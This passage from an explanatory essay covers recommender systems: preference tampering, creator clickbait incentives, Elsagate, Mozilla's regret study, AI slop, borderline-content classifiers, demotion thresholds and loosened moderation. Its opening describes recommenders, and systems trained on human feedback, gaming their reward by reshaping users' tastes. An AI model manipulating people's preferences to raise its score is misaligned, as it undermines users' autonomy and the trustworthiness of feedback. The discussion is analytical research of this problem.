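Even with perfect measurements, someone would have to decide which changes are wrong. Suppose video A is another tennis match and video B is the jazz concert. Dev watches a little less of the concert today than he would have watched of the match, but he comes to love jazz and watches eight minutes of it tomorrow. Now suppose B is instead a video about a secret group that controls the weather, and Dev watches eight minutes of similar videos tomorrow. The viewing times are the same, and a system that chose B to increase tomorrow's viewing exploits user tampering in both cases.

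Asking Dev may not settle the question, because a change in taste can also change how a person judges that change. Dev might want neither video beforehand but be glad of both afterwards. Krueger and colleagues note that training on human feedback has the same weakness, since a system can improve its scores by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues list some changes that seem safe and flag anything far from them, rather than defining bad changes. One candidate is keeping the tastes a user started with, but people change their minds all the time, and a system that worked to prevent this would be manipulative too. Ideally, they would compare the change with what would happen if the user could see and consider everything on the platform. Nobody can observe that, so they use random recommendations as a stand-in. This is a doubtful standard on a site where most videos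 have hardly any viewers. Random recommendations might never show Dev a good jazz concert, so the method would flag the love of jazz along with the belief in weather control. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

Another proposal is to reward the system according to a fixed model of what the user wants, so that it gains nothing by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the model would go out of date. If someone became interested in politics through friends, the system would keep showing them very little of it. Updating the model from the person's clicks would solve this but restore the incentive to change the person, because the system influences the clicks.

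Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the system's incentive to change people without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. People could still change their minds after hearing a good argument. This approach doesn't require a list of acceptable tastes, so it is more practical than judging each change. But it addresses only changes that the system is rewarded for causing. The recommender that Kalimeris and colleagues modelled had no such incentive, and its users' tastes drifted anyway, so a platform would still have to decide when to step in.

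## Why low-quality videos get made and recommended

Recommendations affect what people make as well as what they watch. YouTube pays many creators a share of the advertising revenue from their videos. That revenue depends on views, which depend heavily on the recommender. Creators therefore make more videos like the ones it promotes, and other creators copy them. Past recommendations thus help shape the catalogue from which future recommendations are drawn.

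Suppose a gardening channel posts a lesson on pruning roses and gets 1,000 views. It then posts a similar lesson with a giant snake in the thumbnail and gets 5,000. The gardener will be tempted to keep using snakes, and rivals who don't use them will lose viewers. This can happen even if nobody at YouTube wants more thumbnails like these.

### A model of competing creators

Researchers study this competition with game theory. In some models creators care only about reach, while in others their reward also depends on how well their videos suit viewers, according to *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024). Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add tricks that raise engagement but make a video worse. Each creator makes one video and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of clickbait, g. A simple version uses these formulas:

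engagement = q + g

value to the viewer = q − g + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

Here α is the value of a video that took no effort, and γ is the cost of clickbait relative to quality, which is at least 0 and below 1. People watch a video only if its value is at least zero, which means it is at least as good as doing something else. The platform recommends one video, and its creator earns 1. The next step is to find an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing strategy alone.

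According to one theorem, if all viewers are alike and α is above zero, ranking by engagement leaves them strictly worse off at equilibrium than choosing at random among the videos they would be willing to watch. If α is zero or below, they gain nothing under either rule.

The table shows the equilibrium with two creators, free clickbait and an α of 1. The figures are averages for the recommended video.

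| How the platform chooses | Quality | Clickbait | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

With random recommendations, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances of being recommended, so neither creator makes any. With engagement ranking, both add clickbait until their video is only just worth watching, which happens when g = q + 1, where g is the amount of clickbait and q is quality. They also invest in quality, because viewers tolerate more clickbait in a better video. Each creator varies quality unpredictably between 0 and 1, since a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. The higher of the two quality levels averages 2/3.

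The model therefore predicts well-made videos with as much clickbait as viewers will tolerate, rather than a feed of badly made ones. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets that Milli and colleagues had collected. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feeds. This is weak support because the test measured quality by likes, and anger may itself attract likes.

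Of the options in the table, ranking by quality works best, but platforms can't observe quality directly. Making clickbait take more effort can backfire. If it still takes less effort than improving quality, creators keep using it and have less effort left for the video itself.

If there are two kinds of viewer, one of which minds such tricks more than the other, engagement ranking can do better or worse than random choice. The model also assumes that people can judge a video before watching it, which a misleading thumbnail prevents.

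### Thumbnails, tabloids and Elsagate

When YouTube ranked videos by clicks, uploaders could easily raise a video's ranking with a misleading thumbnail, like the one that fooled the fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. Adding watch time to the ranking removed much of the reward for this, except when people watched the video anyway.

In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on its homepage and began to demote them. These videos probably did well on both clicks and watch time, because curiosity about a scandal can keep people watching to the end even if they wish the homepage had offered something else.

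Elsagate, named after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*, involved different signals. In 2017 parents and journalists drew attention to large numbers of imitation cartoons that showed characters such as Elsa, Spider-Man and Peppa Pig in violent, sexual or frightening scenes. Some were on YouTube Kids, an app for children. The videos' titles often strung together the names of popular characters, which helped them match searches. Small children also tend to watch whatever plays next, so the imitations could collect watch time from viewers who had not chosen them.

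Collaborative filtering probably also helped low-quality videos get recommended. If the same toddlers watched real Peppa Pig episodes and the imitations, a system that identified videos only by ID, not by content, would link the two. YouTube's viewing logs are private, so this is an inference from how its recommender worked at the time.

YouTube's rules now cover several of these tricks. YouTube lists "strange use of children's characters" among the signs of a low-quality children's video, along with jumbled storylines and repeated popular keywords. Such videos may earn little or nothing from advertising, and a channel that focuses on them can lose its share of revenue altogether. In March 2026, YouTube also barred gory or disgusting videos from earning advertising income if they show young-looking characters, human or not, in distress.

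### Mozilla's regretted videos

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made the largest attempt to collect reports of bad recommendations from ordinary viewers. For its *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them report any video they regretted watching. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined. Between July 2020 and May 2021 the volunteers reported 3,362 videos from 91 countries, including Covid-19 conspiracy theories, a sexualised parody of *Toy Story* and false claims of election fraud.

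YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. That is about the share we would expect if recommended videos were no more regrettable than the rest and still made up 70% of watch time, as YouTube said they did in 2018.

Comparing recommendations with search is more informative. Volunteers reported regretting 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. But people who search are looking for something specific, so they should regret fewer videos even if the recommender works reasonably well.

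Other findings fit the idea that regrettable videos do well on the platform. Reported videos had a median of 5,794 views a day, compared with 3,312 for other videos the volunteers had watched. YouTube later took down 189 of the recommended videos, which by then had a total of 160 million views. Nobody outside YouTube can tell how many of those views came from recommendations.

The study's rate of 13.9 per 10,000 describes its volunteers and can't be used as a rate of harm for YouTube as a whole, because the sample is self-selected. The volunteers had joined a campaign that blamed the recommender for bad experiences. They may have seen more bad videos than other people, or reported more of what they saw, and there is no random sample of users to correct for either.

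Selective reporting could account for the gap in regret rates between recommended videos and those found through search. If the volunteers regretted 24 of every 10,000 videos from each source, but reported 58% of the regretted recommendations and only 40% of the regretted videos they had searched for, the recorded rates would be 13.9 and 9.6 per 10,000, as Mozilla found. The same problem affects its finding that regret rates were 60% higher in countries where English isn't the main language. YouTube may enforce its rules less well in other languages, but Mozilla accepts that reporting habits may also differ.

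### Mass-produced AI video

Generative AI has made it cheap to upload videos in bulk. Suppose one upload in 200 becomes popular and earns $50, and the rest earn nothing. The average upload then earns 25 cents. Someone who spends $20 on each video loses money, but someone who spends 5 cents makes an average profit of 20 cents per video, or $2,000 on 10,000 uploads. This works as long as the recommender shows enough new uploads to viewers, even if it doesn't favour AI videos.

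*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) quotes the news site 404 Media describing the tactic as "brute force attacking the algorithms". People now call the product AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated material, usually made to attract views.

There is no good measurement of what share of YouTube's uploads or views is AI-generated. The counts that news reports repeat come mostly from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Kapwing looked at the 100 most popular channels in each country, 15,000 in all, and found that 278 of them, under 2%, posted only AI-generated videos. These 278 channels had more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers in total, and Kapwing estimated their combined income at $117 million a year. The count leaves out channels that use AI for only some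 of their videos, as well as the many small channels that never become popular.

Kapwing also tested what new accounts see. AI slop made up about a fifth of the first 500 Shorts on YouTube (Monitor, *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*) and 59% of the videos on TikTok (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). Slop was most common in the children's category, followed by science and education, health, and history.

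These are the best available figures for recommendations, but they may not match the share that most people see. A new account has no history, so the platform has little information about its owner, and a person who skips AI videos may soon see far fewer. The figures also depend on Kapwing's judgement of what counts as slop. The gap between the two platforms is probably more reliable than either percentage, if Kapwing applied the same standard to both.

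### Deezer's exclusion of AI music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has much better data because it runs a detector on the tracks it receives. It gets nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they account for only 1–3% of streams, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Since 2025, Deezer has kept these tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, and it plans to let users remove them from search results by the end of 2026.

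Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI music's low share of streams to its exclusion from recommendations. This is plausible but unproven, because Deezer has no comparison group of listeners who still get AI music in their recommendations. New tracks of any kind also compete with decades of existing music, so a large share of uploads needn't become a large share of listening.

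Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Uploaders who fake streams to collect royalties don't need recommendations, which may be partly why uploads kept growing after Deezer began excluding AI tracks from recommendations. Deezer withholds royalties for streams it detects as fraudulent, and in July 2026 it said it would start deleting AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

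Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Deezer sells the detector to other companies, so it has an interest in reporting low error rates. Still, software seems to do far better than people. In a survey commissioned by Deezer, 97% of 9,000 respondents failed to tell two AI songs from a human one.

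### YouTube's rules and who judges quality

Deezer's rule concerns only a track's origin, so nobody has to judge the music's quality. The same rule would be harder to apply on YouTube, where one video may combine a human script, a synthetic voice and generated pictures. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) explains that YouTube doesn't block AI videos and that viewers can only try to see fewer of them, for instance by limiting their time on Shorts. YouTube has also built Google's Veo 3 video generator into Shorts. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, nevertheless made "managing AI slop" a priority for 2026, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026).

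YouTube discourages low-quality videos mainly by denying revenue to the channels that post them. Its rule against "inauthentic content", a name it adopted in July 2025, applies to channels full of mass-produced or repetitive videos. In July 2026 it named three kinds of video that can cost a channel its income (The Desk, *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos*, 2026): generic material made from a template; deliberately upsetting videos, such as staged animal rescues, with or without AI; and videos in which AI-generated personas discuss health, money or the law.

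Cutting off payment reduces the profit from each successful upload, but it doesn't by itself stop YouTube from recommending the video. It also has less effect on people who earn their money elsewhere, for example by using AI images to sell dubious health supplements. YouTube sometimes removes channels altogether. In January 2026 it terminated 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views, equal to about 7% of the views Kapwing had counted on all-AI channels (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). In August, creators worried that a change in how YouTube counts views would bring in more slop (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*).

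The July 2026 rule covers both low quality and harm, which are different problems. A slideshow with a synthetic voice reading an encyclopedia article is low quality but harmless, while a well-filmed documentary can persuade people to refuse a vaccine. Some videos are both low quality and harmful. *AI "news" channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes AI-generated channels that draw large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run US states. Mozilla's volunteers regretted many videos that were not harmful by YouTube's standards. Research assistants who checked the regretted videos against YouTube's rules estimated that only 12.2% should have been removed or kept out of recommendations.

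Harm can sometimes be checked against facts, but quality is a matter of judgment. YouTube's own reviewers judge it when deciding whether a channel can be paid, and since they can't watch everything, they may concentrate on the channel's newest and most popular videos. The company also cites viewers' opinions. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* quotes Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, as saying that viewers found the manipulative videos off-putting and "don't want to come back to that channel". That gives YouTube a commercial reason to discourage such videos, as well as one of taste, but it wouldn't apply to slop that people enjoy.

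YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a video is AI slop. Viewers know whether they liked a video, but they may be poor judges of how it was made. Creators who make their own videos but never appear on camera already complain that the crackdown is hurting them, and a survey based on how videos look could hurt them further.

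## Classifiers that keep racy, violent and borderline videos out of recommendations

Viewers can enjoy harmful videos, such as one about a miracle cure, so YouTube also runs classifiers and uses their scores to override the ranker. These programs estimate how likely a video is to belong to a category such as "racy" or "borderline". YouTube uses "borderline" for videos that come close to breaking its rules without breaking them.

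### From written guidelines to demotion

One of YouTube's examples of borderline content is a video claiming that orange juice can cure cancer. To identify such videos, human evaluators follow published guidelines and consider whether a video is inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful. Doctors help with medical claims. Several evaluators review the same video, and YouTube trains a model on their consensus. The model then scores every video on the site, including the great majority that no evaluator has seen. YouTube treats videos that score above a chosen threshold as borderline and recommends them less.

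YouTube doesn't explain which features of a video its model uses. Facebook gave more detail about a similar model in a 2018 post quoted in Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* (2025). That model estimated how likely a professional fact-checker was to call a post false, based on whether the page that shared it had often shared false news, whether the comments expressed disbelief and whether users had marked the post as false. Both companies' models predict human judgements, so they will learn any mistake the evaluators share.

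A simple way to demote a video is to multiply its ranking score by a number below one, such as the 0.1 that Kalimeris and colleagues used in their Facebook experiment. Multiplying by zero would exclude it. YouTube has not published its formula.

Demotion is milder than the two older remedies. Removal takes a video off the site, and age restriction limits it to signed-in adults. Anyone can still watch a demoted video by searching for it or following a link, and YouTube may still recommend it to people who subscribe to the channel. YouTube says it doesn't remove borderline videos because misinformation changes quickly and people often disagree about what counts as it.

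### YouTube's classifiers since 2011

YouTube has added categories one at a time, usually after noticing a problem.

| Year | Videos affected | What YouTube did |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Racy or violent | Kept them out of recommendations |
| 2015 | Sensational, tabloid-style | Demoted them |
| 2016 | Minors in risky situations | Kept them out of recommendations |
| 2019 | Borderline content and harmful misinformation | Demoted them, at first only in the United States |

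Racy and violent videos were a sensible place to start, because a computer can often recognise them from the pictures. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made this point in a November 2018 note that Facebook (2020) later emailed to a Dutch working group on misinformation. Facebook's systems had found 96% of the nudity it removed before any user reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech. These are percentages of what Facebook removed, so they don't measure how much it missed. Hate speech is harder to recognise because a classifier has to interpret a whole sentence to tell whether the speaker is using a racial slur or condemning it. Misinformation is also harder, because checking a claim such as "orange juice cures cancer" requires facts from outside the video.

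The 2019 change began with a small set of American videos and evaluators from across the United States. YouTube named phoney cures, flat-Earth claims and false accounts of the September 11 attacks as targets. By March 2021 it had extended the policy to every country where it operates.

Evaluators also score videos on how "authoritative" they are. They consider what expertise the subject requires, the reputation of the speaker and channel, whether the video delivers what it promises and whether it is satire. The higher the score, the more YouTube promotes the video when the subject is news or information. Someone who watches a video about Covid-19 vaccines should therefore see established news outlets in the "Up Next" panel. YouTube had already begun to favour mainstream news sources in 2017, after hoaxes appeared prominently in searches about a mass shooting in Las Vegas.

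These scores favour institutions with reputations, which helps viewers find a hospital's advice rather than a rumour but puts new channels at a disadvantage even when they are right. Sood (2026), in *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm*, describes a British government plan to make broadcasters such as the BBC easier to find on YouTube and TikTok during emergencies and major news events. YouTube objected that it might have to recommend certain news channels over creators' videos. Its own authoritative scores already promote some sources over others, so the disagreement is partly about whether YouTube or the state decides which sources to trust.

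### What YouTube's figures measure

YouTube's main figures on borderline videos date from 2021 or earlier, and each measures something different.

| Figure | What YouTube counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 70% fall | US watch time of borderline videos that it recommended to people not subscribed to the channel | The same watch time before the 2019 change |
| "Significantly below 1%" | Consumption of borderline videos that came from recommendations | Not stated |
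| Below 0.5% (a target) | Views of borderline videos that came from recommendations | All views on YouTube |

A 70% fall could mean that borderline videos went from 10% of recommended watch time to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The figure also covers only viewing that came through recommendations from channels people didn't subscribe to. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline videos, half of them through these recommendations. Cutting that half by 70% would remove 35 hours, or fewer if some people then found the videos by searching. YouTube says that borderline videos now get most of their views from other sources.

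"Significantly below 1%" could be a share of all viewing or only of recommended viewing, and "consumption" could mean views or watch time. The target is clearer, but a YouTube leaflet restricts it to recommendations from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to and doesn't specify the total used to calculate the percentage. If recommendations supplied 60 of every 100 views, 0.5% of all views would be 0.83% of recommended views. Even 0.5% is 5 million views in every billion. Those views could also be concentrated among a few users. If 2% of users accounted for all of them and watched as many videos per person as other users, a quarter of what they watched would be borderline.

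YouTube also said in its 2019 announcement that the change would affect less than 1% of the content on the platform. This is a share of videos, not of viewing, so it is weak evidence of how often people had been watching the affected videos.

YouTube hasn't explained how it decides which views to count as borderline. If it uses the same classifier that demotes the videos, it will miss the same videos in both steps and undercount borderline views. Human evaluators could avoid this by rating a random sample of recommended views, including videos that the classifier had passed.

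Outsiders can record what YouTube recommends to their own accounts and label the videos themselves, as several audits did after the 2019 change. They can't see the classifier's scores, a list of demoted videos or total watch time, so they can't recalculate any of the three figures. YouTube doesn't appear to have published newer figures or to have reported whether it met its target.

### Where to set the threshold

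Suppose a platform has a million videos, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are borderline. If its classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, the platform demotes 4,500 borderline videos and 9,950 harmless ones. Fewer than a third of the demoted videos are borderline, because harmless videos are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many mistakes.

The platform can change the balance by moving the threshold. The middle row below is the example just given, and the others show invented results for a lower and a higher threshold.

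| Score needed for demotion | Borderline videos caught | Borderline videos missed | Other videos wrongly demoted | Borderline share of demoted videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,850 | 150 | 49,750 | 9% |
| Middle | 4,500 | 500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| High | 3,000 | 2,000 | 995 | 75% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 1,500 more borderline videos and wrongly demotes 8,955 more harmless ones, about six for each extra catch. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds about 114 wrong demotions for each extra catch. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the borderline videos do and how much a wrong demotion hurts a creator. A platform might accept 114 wrong demotions to catch a video that encourages suicide but not to catch one about a flat Earth, so it makes sense to set a different threshold for each category.

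If the 2019 change did apply to under 1% of YouTube's videos, its real classifier must wrongly flag fewer than about 1% of them, but we can't tell from this what share of its demotions are mistakes. YouTube has 29 billion videos, so 1% is 290 million. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers handled more than two million items a day, and at that pace reviewing 290 million videos would take almost five months. Having people review only the most-viewed videos would be far quicker, since most videos have hardly any viewers.

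A classifier that catches 90% of borderline videos may prevent much less than 90% of their recommended views. If the 5,000 borderline videos would have had 5 million recommended views, spread evenly, catching 90% of the videos would prevent 90% of the views. But if the 500 missed videos would have had 3 million of those views, excluding the other 4,500 would prevent only 40%. This could happen if the people who get the most views are also the most skilled at staying just below the classifier's threshold.

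A platform can increase a demotion gradually with the classifier's score, so that it treats videos just above and just below a threshold similarly. A doubtful case might lose a tenth of its reach, and a clear one nearly all of it. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the size of a demotion may depend on its systems' confidence in a prediction and on how often the person who posted the content has broken its rules.

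### Whether people engage more with content near the line

Zuckerberg explained in his note why Facebook wanted such a scale. The company's research suggested that wherever it drew the line for what it allowed, people engaged more with content the closer it came to that line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He wrote that this applied to almost every category, including suggestive photographs and offensive posts that did not count as hate speech.

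His remedy was to reduce distribution more steeply than engagement rises. The numbers here are invented.

| Type of post | Engagement with normal distribution | Share of normal distribution | Resulting engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the line | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Closer | 14 | 60% | 8.4 |
| Just inside the line | 20 | 20% | 4 |

A creator who wants engagement now does best by staying far from the line. Zuckerberg argued that banning more content would not have this effect. If Facebook banned the third type of post and stopped reducing distribution, the second would become the most engaging type it allowed, and creators would move towards the new line.

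YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average than other content. Its surveys found that most viewers don't want such videos, and when it demoted tabloid-style ones, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with not limiting them. It also says people upload far more videos claiming the Earth is flat than round, but the flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average.

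The flat-Earth comparison is weak evidence. YouTube had been demoting flat-Earth videos since 2019, which should reduce their views however appealing they are. An average can also hide a few very popular videos. If 99 flat-Earth videos have ten views each and one has 100,000, the average is about 1,010, less than the average for a set of geography lessons with 2,000 views each. Most videos saying the Earth is round are also probably lessons, which schools may assign.

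The tabloid result is better evidence. It is compatible with Zuckerberg's claim because a video can hold people's attention and still reduce their total time on the site. Suppose a viewer watches a scandal video for six minutes, feels cheated and closes YouTube. Without that recommendation, they would have watched one cooking video for four minutes and another for five. The scandal video gets more watch time than either cooking video, but demoting it raises the viewer's total from six minutes to nine.

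Facebook's data seem to show both effects. Zuckerberg wrote that near-nudity had drawn more engagement on average before Facebook began to discourage it. Yet in the experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues, people interacted more overall after Facebook showed them less of it. A system that predicts only the response to the next item would keep recommending such videos, even though the company would gain from showing fewer. The companies were also discussing different content, since Zuckerberg included nudity and offensive speech, while YouTube mostly discussed conspiracy theories and tabloid material.

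Data from outside the big platforms suggest that how audiences respond to sensitive content depends on both the category and the measure. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, matched content warnings with 22.9 million film ratings and 45.9 million "kudos", or likes, on a fan-fiction site. Films with a warning for blood or gore were rated 0.15 stars lower on average, on a five-star scale. Fan fiction tagged as pornographic had about 35 more likes than other works, against an overall average of 150, while stories with a warning for death had 40 fewer. There was no clear difference for violence. These are correlations, and a film with a gore warning may be well within every platform's rules.

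Neither company has published the data behind its claim, and each claim suited the company that made it. Zuckerberg presented the problem as a general human tendency, also found in tabloids and cable news. YouTube was answering the charge that it profits from harmful videos. Press reports say YouTube had earlier rejected engineers' plans to stop recommending borderline extremist videos because the change might reduce engagement. The tabloid result suggests this fear may have been mistaken, at least for that category.

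YouTube also argues that borderline videos cost it money, since many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. However, Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, cites an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that 100 English-language channels it classed as publishing hate speech would earn $13.3 million from advertising in 2026. YouTube's share would be $6 million, about 0.01% of its yearly revenue. Woods concludes that this is too little to explain weak enforcement, and that the more likely reason is that enforcement takes staff and time and loses creators' goodwill.

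### Errors that averages hide

The best-known mistake involved Restricted Mode, an optional setting that schools, libraries and parents use to hide videos with mature themes. In March 2017, creators noticed that it was hiding harmless videos about LGBTQ life, such as people describing how they came out to their families. YouTube apologised, and the next month it fixed a fault and made 12 million more videos available in the mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. Restricted Mode is separate from demotion, but a recommendation classifier could make the same kind of error.

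An overall error rate would not reveal such a problem. Suppose 10,000 of the 995,000 harmless videos in the threshold example are about LGBTQ life, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, or 1,000. If it also flags 8,950 of the remaining 985,000, the overall error rate is still 1%, but the LGBTQ videos are 11 times as likely as the others to lose their recommendations. Finding this requires measuring the error rate for each group separately. YouTube says that in 2017 it began checking its systems for fairness to groups such as LGBTQ people, but it does not give the results.

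In 2019 several LGBTQ creators sued YouTube, alleging that its algorithms steered viewers away from their channels. A court dismissed the case in 2021 because YouTube is not part of the government and because US law protects platforms from many such claims. The court did not decide whether the algorithms had treated the channels unfairly.

Some errors come from the human ratings. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. Combining several ratings helps if the mistakes are independent. If each evaluator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. A majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But if all five misunderstand the same joke, five ratings are no better than one. A majority vote also hides disagreement unless the training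 data include the split, such as three to two.

Working in several languages adds further errors. During Brazil's 2026 election, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta's software had translated a comment calling his rival a "future prisoner" as "future president" (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). A classifier working from that translation would label the insult as praise. YouTube said borderline watch time from recommendations also fell outside the United States, but gave no figures.

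Language models can now do some of the human evaluators' work, and uploaders disguise videos to escape detection, so the classifiers' rates of false positives and false negatives keep changing.

### Hidden demotion and free expression

When a platform removes a video, its creator knows and can appeal, but a creator whose video is demoted sees only a fall in views, which could equally mean that the audience has lost interest. Users who suspect that a platform has hidden their posts without telling them call this "shadow banning". Facebook's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (September 2021) gave the company's first public list of what it demotes, almost three years after Zuckerberg's note.

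YouTube still limits the reach of videos without telling their creators. In October 2026 it began to favour original Shorts over re-uploaded copies. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, reports that YouTube gave no start date, no recovery period and no screen where a channel could check its status. An honest creator can't correct a mistake under such a system. The usual argument for secrecy is that a notice would help dishonest creators, who could upload slightly different versions of a video until the notice stopped appearing.

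Facebook's newest rule shows that platforms can tell creators when they limit recommendations, at least for some categories. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a December 2026 policy of limiting recommendations of realistic AI-generated posts that their creators haven't labelled. Facebook notifies the creator, who can either add the label or ask for a review. Notice is easier here than for borderline videos because adding a label is a clear remedy, whereas the maker of the orange-juice video would have to change the video's claims.

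Supporters of demotion say that it respects free expression, since people can still post and find the videos. Platformer cites the technologist Aza Raskin's distinction between freedom of speech and "freedom of reach". The objection is that on a site where most viewing comes from recommendations, demotion takes away most of a speaker's potential audience, even though the speech is legal and the platform's own rules allow it. This objection has some force when a classifier makes several mistakes for each correct demotion, but less when the alternative is removal or when the platform would otherwise promote the video to millions of people who never asked for it.

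US law hasn't settled how to treat demotion. Techdirt, a blog critical of Judge Davila's August 2026 decision in the California case, summarised the ruling as protecting a platform's right to block speech but not its recommendations. Demotion is hard to classify under that distinction because it means recommending something less.

### Looser rules since 2025

Meta had started to retreat from demotion before 2025. According to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, it replaced its general guideline for borderline content with "personalized ranking" in October 2023. It now makes such content less visible to people who prefer not to see it. But if Zuckerberg was right that people engage with content they dislike, their preferences are hard to infer from their behaviour. Personalisation may also give the least protection to people who are strongly drawn to such material.

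In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end professional fact-checking in the United States. He argued in a video statement that wrongly censoring even 1% of posts affects millions of people, which is the problem in the middle row of the threshold table. Meta responded by moving towards the high row. It said it would drop most demotions of posts that its systems only predicted might break the rules, and require more confidence for the rest.

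Meta also stopped demoting misinformation in the United States altogether, according to Platformer, which had seen an internal document. Meta had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. A higher threshold would have reduced wrong demotions while still catching the clearest hoaxes, so concern about errors doesn't fully explain why Meta switched the system off. In July 2025 Meta's change log listed fourteen more guidelines as removed, including those for sensational health claims, unsafe reporting about suicide and posts by people who repeatedly broke its rules.

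YouTube reviewers used to remove a video if a quarter or more of it broke the rules. For videos in the public interest, such as discussions of elections, race or immigration, the limit is now half, according to TechSpot's *YouTube relaxes moderation rules to allow more controversial content*. BU Today's *YouTube Is the Latest Media Platform to Loosen Content Moderation* reports that the change took effect in December 2024 without a public announcement. A year later, YouTube added public-interest exceptions to its published guidelines for material such as campaign speeches and parliamentary proceedings. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) lists the policies affected.

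These changes apply to removals, and YouTube doesn't appear to have withdrawn its 2019 policy on recommendations. But videos that reviewers would once have taken down can now stay up, so how many people see them depends more on the borderline classifier and the ranker. It is unclear whether YouTube demotes the videos it now leaves up under the new limit.

By late 2026 Meta was relying on volunteers and automation for much of this work. Its Community Notes let users add information to posts but, unlike fact-checkers' earlier ratings, did not lower false posts in the feed. The November midterms were the first nationwide US vote under the new arrangement, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that some of the notes did not check facts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*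 that Meta had begun testing the programme in 16 Latin American countries in September.

Wallace reports that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. If reviewers still made mistakes in 10% of cases, the models would make them in 8.7%. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. The same month, a Brazilian court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally after Lula's campaign complained of restrictions. Meta blamed technical errors, but prosecutors replied that the errors differed between the candidates. A lower average error rate doesn't show whether errors affect both candidates equally, just as it would not have revealed the problem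 with Restricted Mode.

The US government is also putting pressure on YouTube over demotion. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked the public about shadow banning and lost advertising income in 2025, and by August 2026 it was considering a lawsuit against YouTube (MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026)). Investigators were examining whether YouTube broke its own rules when it banned or down-ranked content, according to unnamed sources cited in *Федеральна торгова комісія США розслідує діяльність YouTube через політику соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026). The commission had not accused the company of wrongdoing. Such a case would depend on what YouTube had promised its users, so it could push the company to explain its demotions more fully or to promise less.

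## Whether recommendations lead viewers to extreme political videos

A common charge against YouTube's recommender is that it leads people down a "rabbit hole". Someone watches an ordinary political video, accepts a recommendation for a slightly more extreme one, and after enough steps is watching white nationalists. For this to be right, YouTube must recommend extreme videos to people who haven't been watching them, and those people must click. The recommendations must also get more extreme as they keep watching, and they must end up watching more extreme material than they would have without recommendations. To call this radicalisation, we would also need to know that the videos change what people believe, which takes a different kind of experiment.

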